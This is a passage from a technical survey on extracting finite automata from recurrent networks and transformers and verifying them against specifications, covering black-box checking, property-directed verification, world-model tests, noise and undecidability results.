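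With the faulty gatekeeper, it needs no equivalence tests. The first hypothesis accepts every word, so comparing it with the specification returns 000, the shortest forbidden word. The network rejects 000, so this word is a counterexample to the hypothesis. After L* refills its table, the second hypothesis contains the faulty transition, and the comparison returns 0001, which the network accepts.

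Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, measured the savings on 77 systems. These were controllers from ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, and implementations of the Bluetooth, SSH and DTLS protocols. None were neural networks. A program simulated each system from a model that earlier researchers had learned. The specifications were safety properties, which a finite sequence of events can violate.

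The systems violated their specifications in 310 known ways. Black-box checking found 304 of these violations in at least one of 50 runs, and an average of 278 per run. For the 118 violations in systems that L# could learn completely, black-box checking needed on average 3 percent of the queries required to learn the full model first, and never more than 53 percent. When it found a violation, the hypothesis had 17 states on average, compared with 210 for the complete models. One controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 requirements.

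Part of the saving came from a monitor that checks the answer to every query against the specification. With the faulty gatekeeper, the monitor would report 0001 as soon as L* queried it to fill a cell of its table. On average, black-box checking used 79 percent as many queries with the monitor as without it.

The query savings were much smaller when a system satisfied a requirement. On the 43 fully learned systems that satisfied at least one, the whole procedure took on average 92 percent of the queries that ordinary learning needed, and as much as 117 percent. The program also had access to the known model, which an analyst would not have, and stopped testing as soon as the hypothesis matched it.

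Pellen and colleagues also tested the systems directly against the specifications, without learning a model. This found 32 of the 48 violations that black-box checking had found, using ten times as many tests as black-box checking had used queries. However, the comparison is biased toward black-box checking, because they chose violations that it had found with moderate effort.

### Property-directed verification of recurrent networks

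Khmelnitsky and colleagues adapted this loop to recurrent networks in 2020. When a hypothesis satisfies the specification, their method samples random words to look for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. It can ignore words that only the hypothesis accepts, because a violation must be a word the network accepts. Any violation the method reports is real. If it reports none, then with probability at least 1 − γ, a random word has less than an ε chance of being a violation.

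To test the method, they generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each. They produced 138 specifications by turning some of the automata's rejecting states into accepting ones. Each specification therefore allowed everything the LSTM was supposed to accept, so any violation was an error in the network. Both ε and γ were 0.0005, and each run had a limit of ten minutes.

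| Method | Average time | Specifications found violated | Average length of violation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing against the specification | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extraction did badly, probably because many runs reached the time limit. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

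Random testing found violations of at least 13 specifications that the property-directed method missed. The method's average time was 21 seconds, so at most about four runs could have reached the time limit. In most of the misses, it therefore probably reported that a network satisfied its specification when it did not. This is compatible with the guarantee, because the violations may have been rarer than ε. Random testing also ran each network on about ten times as many words.

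The automaton can also extend one violation to a family of them. In the product for the faulty gatekeeper, the pair (Clear, Locked) has a loop on 1, so 00011, 000111 and so on are violations too. Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated this step. Their program takes loops that start at a state along the violation, repeats each loop 1 to 100 times and runs the network on the resulting words. If more than 20 of them are violations, it reports a "faulty flow". It found one for 81 of the 109 violations. In one example, the network wrongly accepted *abcee* and also accepted every word made of up to 100 repetitions of *abce* followed by *e*.

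They also trained seven networks to recognize chains of contact through which a disease could spread, using records of who had met whom in places such as schools and hospitals. The specification allowed any chain in which each person had met the next. Property-directed verification found a violation in every network in 0.4 seconds on average, using hypotheses with only two states. Each violation was a single pair of people who had never met. Random testing took about the same time, but the chains it found averaged 13 people and one had 71, which makes the error harder to see.

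### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of violations, C ∩ B, instead of a model of the network. To answer a membership query, a program runs the network on the word and separately checks whether the word is forbidden. It answers yes only if the network accepts a forbidden word, so the first yes proves a violation. Because the method never builds a product automaton, the specification can be any program that classifies words, even another neural network.

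If L* runs to the end, it returns an automaton that approximately describes the violations. For the faulty gatekeeper, the exact automaton has seven states, one for each reachable pair in the earlier product. If the network has no violations, the target is the empty set, which needs only one state however complicated the network is.

This explains why the method was so fast on the cruise controller, where every run returned the empty set in under a second. The first hypothesis is already the empty set, so the learner stops after one batch of random words without a violation. Finding no violation this way is therefore no stronger evidence than plain random testing would give, and it depends on D in the same way.

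The method was more informative for a network that classified logs of a distributed file system as normal or abnormal. On a test set of 33,600 logs, the network classified no abnormal log as normal. Mayr and colleagues checked the rule that a normal log must not contain any of the 12 symbols (out of 29) that occurred only in abnormal logs. Every run found violations, and finding the first one took one to six seconds on average, depending on the settings.

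In another experiment, they deliberately trained a network for an online shop on sequences that broke two rules. The method found violations of both. For the rule against paying with an empty cart, finding the first violation took less than four seconds on average. For the rule against two payments in a row, it took 37 to 81 seconds, longer than the 8 to 36 seconds it took to extract an automaton from the network.

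### Data values and robustness

All these methods need a finite alphabet, which rules out sequences of arbitrary numbers, such as prices. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts automata with registers, which can store numbers from the input. Each transition can depend on how the current number compares with the registers or with constants. For example, an automaton that recognizes increasing sequences needs one register to store the previous number.

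Their main example is a price pattern that some traders use, in which each peak is higher than the last peak and each trough is higher than the last trough. The sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8 fits, because its peaks are 5 and 9 and its troughs are −1, 3 and 6. An automaton with three registers can recognize the pattern by storing the last trough, the last peak and the previous price.

They check robustness, which means that small changes to a sequence do not change its classification. In the example, the automaton still accepts if the final 8 falls by less than 5, but rejects if it falls by 5 or more. To find such limits, a program combines the complement of the automaton with a second automaton that adds up the size of the changes. The smallest change that flips the classification corresponds to a shortest path in a graph. Although the numbers can take infinitely many values, the graph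 can be finite because the measure of size is linear and the transitions only compare numbers, so it is enough to consider changes that move values to the boundaries of these comparisons. For a fixed number of registers, the search takes polynomial time.

If the search finds a nearby sequence that the automaton classifies differently, the program runs the network on it. If the network's classification also changes, the network is certainly not robust at that point. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample for the learner. The program accepts the automaton when it agrees with the network on enough random sequences and its classification does not change near any of those sequences.

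With about 600 samples, as in Hong and colleagues' settings, this gives 95 percent confidence that the automaton is unstable on at most 0.5 percent of the inputs where it agrees with the network. This bound applies to the automaton, but the network may disagree with the automaton on a neighboring sequence that the sampling distribution almost never produces. Hong and colleagues treat an accepted automaton as a certificate of the network's robustness, which is more than the theorem establishes.

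The experiments covered LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages with four distance measures, for a total of 144 cases. The table shows the results for three ways of learning the automata.

| Learner | Robust | Not robust | No result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, in the style of L* | 19 | 73 | 52 | 15 hours |
| Constraint solver | 34 | 102 | 8 | 80 hours |
| Local search | 32 | 104 | 8 | 37 hours |

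The query learner did worst partly because it ran out of time on the price patterns. Its queries also included sequences unlike the training data, on which the networks' behavior did not always fit a register automaton. A verdict of "not robust" doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because changing one number in an increasing sequence can break the pattern, and even a network that had learned the pattern perfectly would be sensitive to that change.

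### Testing a generative model against a known automaton

An analyst who already knows the correct automaton can compare a network with it state by state, without extracting an automaton from the network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases such a test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, under which two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

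They first show why checking that a model's next symbol is legal isn't enough. In a simplified game of Connect Four, players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. A model that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 disks, its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. Two positions may also allow the same moves now and differ only in which moves are legal much later.

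The test therefore uses the shortest continuations that separate two states, which Vafa and colleagues call the Myhill–Nerode boundary. For the gatekeeper, the only such continuation that is allowed in Clear but not in One is 00. The test has two parts:

- **Compression:** For two histories that lead to the same state, the boundary is empty. The test lowers the model's score if it allows a continuation after one history but not the other.
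- **Distinction:** For two histories that lead to different states, recall measures how much of the true boundary the model reproduces. Precision measures how much of the model's own boundary is correct.

In the main experiment, a continuation counted as allowed if each of its symbols had a probability above 1 percent, and the results depend on this threshold.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with the origin and the destination. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, or random walks.

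| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. Without detours, at least 96 percent of each model's routes were valid. When detours replaced one in ten of a model's turns with a random legal turn, the first two models rarely recovered. The random-walk model usually recovered, but only 51 percent of its routes were valid when three quarters of its turns were replaced by the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

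Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had recovered the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas dispute this for the random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They found accurate representations of almost all intersections in its activations, and showed that changing the represented position changed the model's route accordingly. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the model represented both routes as ending at the same, correct intersection.

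They trace the failures to later parts of the ride. The model's representations of intersections lie close together. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the model can confuse it with another one. If the two have different streets, the next turn may be illegal. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the initial routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model confused the two histories at the point where the test compares them. But illegal turns did occur in 8.5 percent of rides between randomly chosen points, and a behavioral specification forbids them whatever their cause.

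Other researchers have changed the training or the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) limits the test to shorter routes, partly to separate map errors from difficulties with long-range planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several symbols at once improves compression but slightly reduces distinction precision.

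*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the probability threshold by looking for a definite violation. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each play against a program that makes only legal moves. The program tries to reach a position where the transformer's most likely reply is illegal. This method also works when the rules are too complicated for a DFA.

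All 24 models made illegal moves in some games. The best attack on the models trained on random games chose the move that gave some illegal reply the highest probability. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against this attack, compared with 17 percent when its opponent played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability.

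## Why extraction fails on large models

Exact learning has worked best on networks that read few symbols, give stable answers and follow a rule with few states. Large language models rarely meet these conditions. They read tens of thousands of different tokens, often sample their answers at random, and have learned nested patterns. Each of these properties makes extraction harder in a different way, and the remedies are only partial.

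### Large alphabets

The bound kn² grows in proportion to the number of symbols, so a language model's vocabulary makes the number of queries enormous. Most of these queries are probably redundant, because many tokens should have the same effect on a given decision.

A symbolic automaton takes advantage of this by labeling its transitions with conditions, such as "at least 800", instead of single symbols. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) extends L* to learn such machines. Its learner starts with one input value and adds others as counterexamples reveal them. Suppose that in some state the inputs 2, 7 and 10 have one effect and 5 has another. The learner's hypothesis then treats 6 like 5, and every other whole number like 2, 7 and 10. If 6 actually behaves like 7, a counterexample containing 6 corrects the hypothesis.

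The number of queries then depends on how many values the learner needs to determine the conditions, and the alphabet can be infinite. Irie and colleagues tested the method on two models from engineering software, one of a Mars helicopter and one of an automatic gearbox, both with inputs that include numbers. Learning the helicopter model took 36 input values and about 6,500 membership queries, while the gearbox model took 68 values and about 86,400 queries.

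Answering equivalence queries is the hardest step, and these experiments made it easy by using a program that had a complete model of the target. Irie and colleagues concede that this is not very realistic. The program also built its counterexamples only from the values that matter, which someone studying a network would have to find by testing.

Numbers also have an order, so the answer for one number can apply to a whole interval, but tokens have no useful order. A condition such as "any token except these five" could still replace thousands of rows, but the exceptions can be hard to find. If one token in 100,000 has a special effect in some state, choosing the next token at random finds it on average once in 100,000 tries.

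### A poor abstraction makes a network look random

The analyst can also reduce the alphabet before learning starts by sorting inputs into a few classes and treating each class as a symbol. The result depends heavily on which classes the analyst chooses.

Suppose a deterministic network approves money transfers below $800 and blocks the rest. An analyst who doesn't know the threshold labels transfers below $500 "small" and those from $500 to $1,000 "large". To query the network about a large transfer, a program has to pick a specific amount. If it picks at random from that range, the network approves 60 percent of large transfers and blocks 40 percent. The table has only one cell for this query, but the answers contradict each other, so the analyst may conclude that the network decides by chance.

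Always using the same amount, such as $600, would remove the contradictions, but the extracted automaton would then approve every large transfer, including those the network blocks, and nothing in the table would reveal the mistake.

The remedy is to split a class when the network treats two of its members differently. If the network approves $600 and blocks $900, the program can find the threshold to the nearest dollar by binary search, with about nine more queries. Falk Howar and coauthors automated the refinement of such classes in 2011.

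Text is harder to split because there is no natural scale between two messages on which to search for a boundary. Analysts instead write labeling rules by hand or let a language model choose the labels, as in the ATLAS study of security agents. A specification extracted this way holds for the network only if the network responds in the same way to all messages with the same label. For example, even if the automaton never allows a transfer after a warning, the network might allow one after some messages labeled "warning". Muškardin, whose extractions used networks trained on formal languages, also considers what level of abstraction would make the method work for natural language.

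### Counting and nesting

Even with a small alphabet, a rule can require too many states. For balanced brackets of two kinds, an automaton needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, plus one for strings that can no longer become valid. With nesting up to depth d, that makes 2ᵈ⁺¹ states. Depth 4 takes 32 states, and depth 9 takes 1,024, about the size at which L*-NSP became too slow. Depth 20 takes about two million.

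A context-free grammar can place a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, so one grammar covers every nesting depth. A balanced string is either empty or has the form (S)S or {S}S, where each S is itself a balanced string.

When L* learns a language that is not regular, it proposes larger and larger automata. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, infer a grammar from how these automata grow. For example, if each word is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the first automaton might accept only ab, the next also aabb, and the next also aaabbb. Each step inserts another copy of the same small piece, which accepts ab, into the middle of the previous automaton. The algorithm compares successive automata to find the inserted piece and where it was attached, then turns the repeated step into the grammar rules S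 → ab and S → aSb.

If the sequence follows rules of this kind perfectly, the algorithm provably recovers them. Real sequences contain mistakes, some from the network and some from L*. Pieces created by these mistakes seldom repeat, so Yellin and Weiss ignored any piece that appeared only once. In the run on a's and b's, L* produced 18 automata, and the correct piece appeared 16 times.

They trained a very small LSTM, with 10 hidden values per layer, on 10,000 samples from each of 15 languages:

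| Type of language | Correct grammar | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part repeated n times, then another part n times | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nested brackets, some made of several letters | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variants, such as brackets with neutral letters between them | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In three of the four failures, each matching part could take two forms, at least one of them two letters long. In the fourth, the sequence abc could appear between brackets. The method also covers only some context-free languages.

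A correct grammar is a good guess at the rule behind the training data, but it does not describe the network exactly. The network becomes less accurate as nesting gets deeper, which is why Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to extend to unlimited depth. Checking the grammar will therefore miss network errors such as the unbalanced word that the parentheses network of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav accepted.

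### Why a finite context window does not help

In theory, any fixed decision a real language model makes about its input is regular, so a finite automaton can describe it without a grammar. The model's context window is finite and can hold only finitely many different inputs, so the automaton could use each possible content of the window as a state.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible window contents. L* would merge all contents that lead to the same later answers, so a simple rule might leave very few states. But brackets nested up to 20 deep still leave two million states after merging, even though a string nested that deep can be as short as 40 symbols. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent automaton, but their bound on its size is doubly exponential in the size of the transformer,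 so it is no more useful than the count of window contents.

### Noisy answers

A language model that samples its output can answer the same question differently each time. Answers can vary even without sampling. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms, so a borderline verdict may change between runs.

L* treats every answer as final, so one wrong answer can damage the automaton. Suppose the network wrongly rejects 0010 in the finished gatekeeper table. The history 001 then has the row 101, which matches no existing state, so the learner adds a fifth state that the correct automaton doesn't have. If the network wrongly rejects 100 instead, the history 1 has the same row as One, and the automaton counts a confirmation as an unconfirmed request. With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one error is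 17 percent for the 19 words in this table and 95 percent for a table with 300 different words.

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, added noise to the answers of several hundred random DFAs and learned automata from the noisy answers, using Kearns and Vazirani's tree algorithm with Angluin's random tests. They examined whether each learned automaton was closer to the original DFA than the noisy system was.

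When the noise was random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the original system than to the noisy one. This held both when the noisy system reversed the verdict on a small random share of words and when it changed random letters before classifying a word. When the noise followed a rule, for example when the verdict also depended on a counter, the learned automaton was closer to the noisy system.

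Ye and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the noise. They prove that randomly reversing verdicts almost surely produces a language so irregular that no program could list its words. The learner therefore finds no pattern in the random noise, whereas a counter follows a pattern that the learner approximates.

A trained network's errors probably resemble the counter more than random noise, because the same weights produce both the errors and the correct answers. L* should therefore reproduce many of the errors. A descriptive specification should include them, but they can make the automaton very large, as in the first TAYSIR task, where 7,708 states were not enough.

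Noise also makes it hard to know when to stop. If 1 percent of the verdicts are wrong, the correct automaton disagrees with the system on about 53 of the 5,299 words in Angluin's first batch (for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01), so the learner rejects it and keeps adding states. Ye and colleagues therefore limited the number of rounds, and found that an earlier, smaller hypothesis can be almost as close as the last one.

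When repeated runs give independent answers, a majority vote greatly reduces errors. If each run is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority of 15 runs is wrong about once in 30,000 queries, so 300 queries have a 99 percent chance of containing no errors. Voting works poorly for inputs that the network accepts about half the time. The teacher could answer "don't know" for these, as in the method of Stan and colleagues. They developed it for verifying distributed systems and did not test it on neural networks.

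### The price of learning random behavior

Sometimes the randomness is part of what the analyst wants to describe. Each cell of the table must then hold a probability, which the learner has to estimate from repeated runs. By a standard bound that Ye and colleagues use, estimating a probability to within α, with a chance of at most γ of missing by more, takes

ln(2/γ) / (2α²)

samples. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, that is 1,060 samples. A machine with 50 states and 4 inputs has about 10,000 cells, so filling the table could take more than ten million samples.

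Reaching the right history can take even more runs. If a history includes ten outputs that each had a probability of one half, it recurs about once in 1,024 runs, so collecting 1,060 samples of what follows takes about a million runs. The learner for random Mealy machines in Muškardin's thesis compares histories with statistical tests instead of checking whether their rows are equal.

A language model is easier to study in this respect than a robot or a game, because the analyst can write any history into the prompt and an interface that returns next-token probabilities removes the need for most sampling. Neither advantage helps if the environment the model acts in is also random.

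### What no algorithm can decide

An exact equivalence check would catch every error that random tests miss, but Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can perform this check for recurrent networks with unlimited precision. It follows that no algorithm can compute the distance between such a network and a probabilistic automaton, under any measure of distance, because a distance of zero would mean that the two are equivalent. They also proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a network gives some word in a regular set a weight above a chosen threshold. Whether a network could produce a forbidden word is a question of this kind.

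Limiting word length makes the comparison possible, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of digits in the limit.

If the network and the automaton both assign valid probabilities, a program can decide whether their probabilities for any word differ by more than 0.01, with no limit on word length. It lists words until the listed words account for at least 99 percent of the total probability in each model. Each remaining word has a probability of at most 0.01 in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than that. This test is nearly worthless for a model that writes long texts. If no text has a probability above 0.01 in either model, the two pass however different they are.

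Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that this comparison is NP-hard with a length limit, even for networks that store each number in two bits. This result has limited relevance to extraction because the proof doesn't show that the deterministic automata L* returns are equally hard to compare with a network. The network in the proof is trivial, since its output depends only on the length of the word. All the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow several transitions at once.

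Transformers raise similar obstacles. Sälzer and colleagues prove that whether an idealized transformer encoder accepts at least one word is undecidable, even if its precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Limiting the input length makes the question decidable, but it is still NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if measured against the number of digits in the limit.

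The difficult cases in the work of Bergsträßer and colleagues are transformers that check long counts. One example accepts only words that contain the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and a separator. The shortest such word has 96 symbols, and each extra bit more than doubles the length. In a more elaborate construction, the transformer's size grows polynomially with n, but its shortest accepted word has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols.

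Transformers that cannot represent such counters may be easier to verify. For one restricted form of attention, Bergsträßer and colleagues lower the complexity of this problem from EXPSPACE to NEXPTIME, which is still impractical in the worst case. They consider it an open question whether training can produce transformers this compact.

A network can also carry behavior that no efficient set of queries reveals.

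### One narrow decision

An analyst may not need to describe the whole model. Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether a software agent may release a new version of a program. Only three events matter: a test passes, a test fails, or a person approves the release. The analyst writes one fixed message for each event and asks the model for a yes or no after each sequence of messages. If the decision depends on ten states, then with three events kn² is 300 queries. Running each query 15 times to reduce noise takes 4,500 runs, which is feasible even for a large model. A program can then check whether the extracted automaton ever allows a release without approval.

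The best evidence that this could work comes from Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, who extracted automata from prompted general-purpose language models. The tasks were artificial, but on five simple languages the automata were right about at least 94 percent of new strings. Extraction did not always succeed even with a small alphabet, and it failed for the larger model on two kinds of brackets.

The register automata of Hong and colleagues show that a narrow decision, such as recognizing their price pattern, doesn't need a finite alphabet. But the time to check robustness grows exponentially with the number of registers, so checking is practical only if the decision depends on a few stored values. Each of their networks had learned a single task, so the results don't show whether a general-purpose model makes such decisions as simply.

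In the release example, the automaton's predictions would also have to hold when the messages are worded differently. The 300 queries use one message for "a test fails", but in practice the model would receive many different error reports. The analyst can replace each message with several realistic versions and compare the model's answers with the automaton's predictions. If they often disagree, the model is responding to details that the three symbols leave out, and the alphabet needs more symbols.
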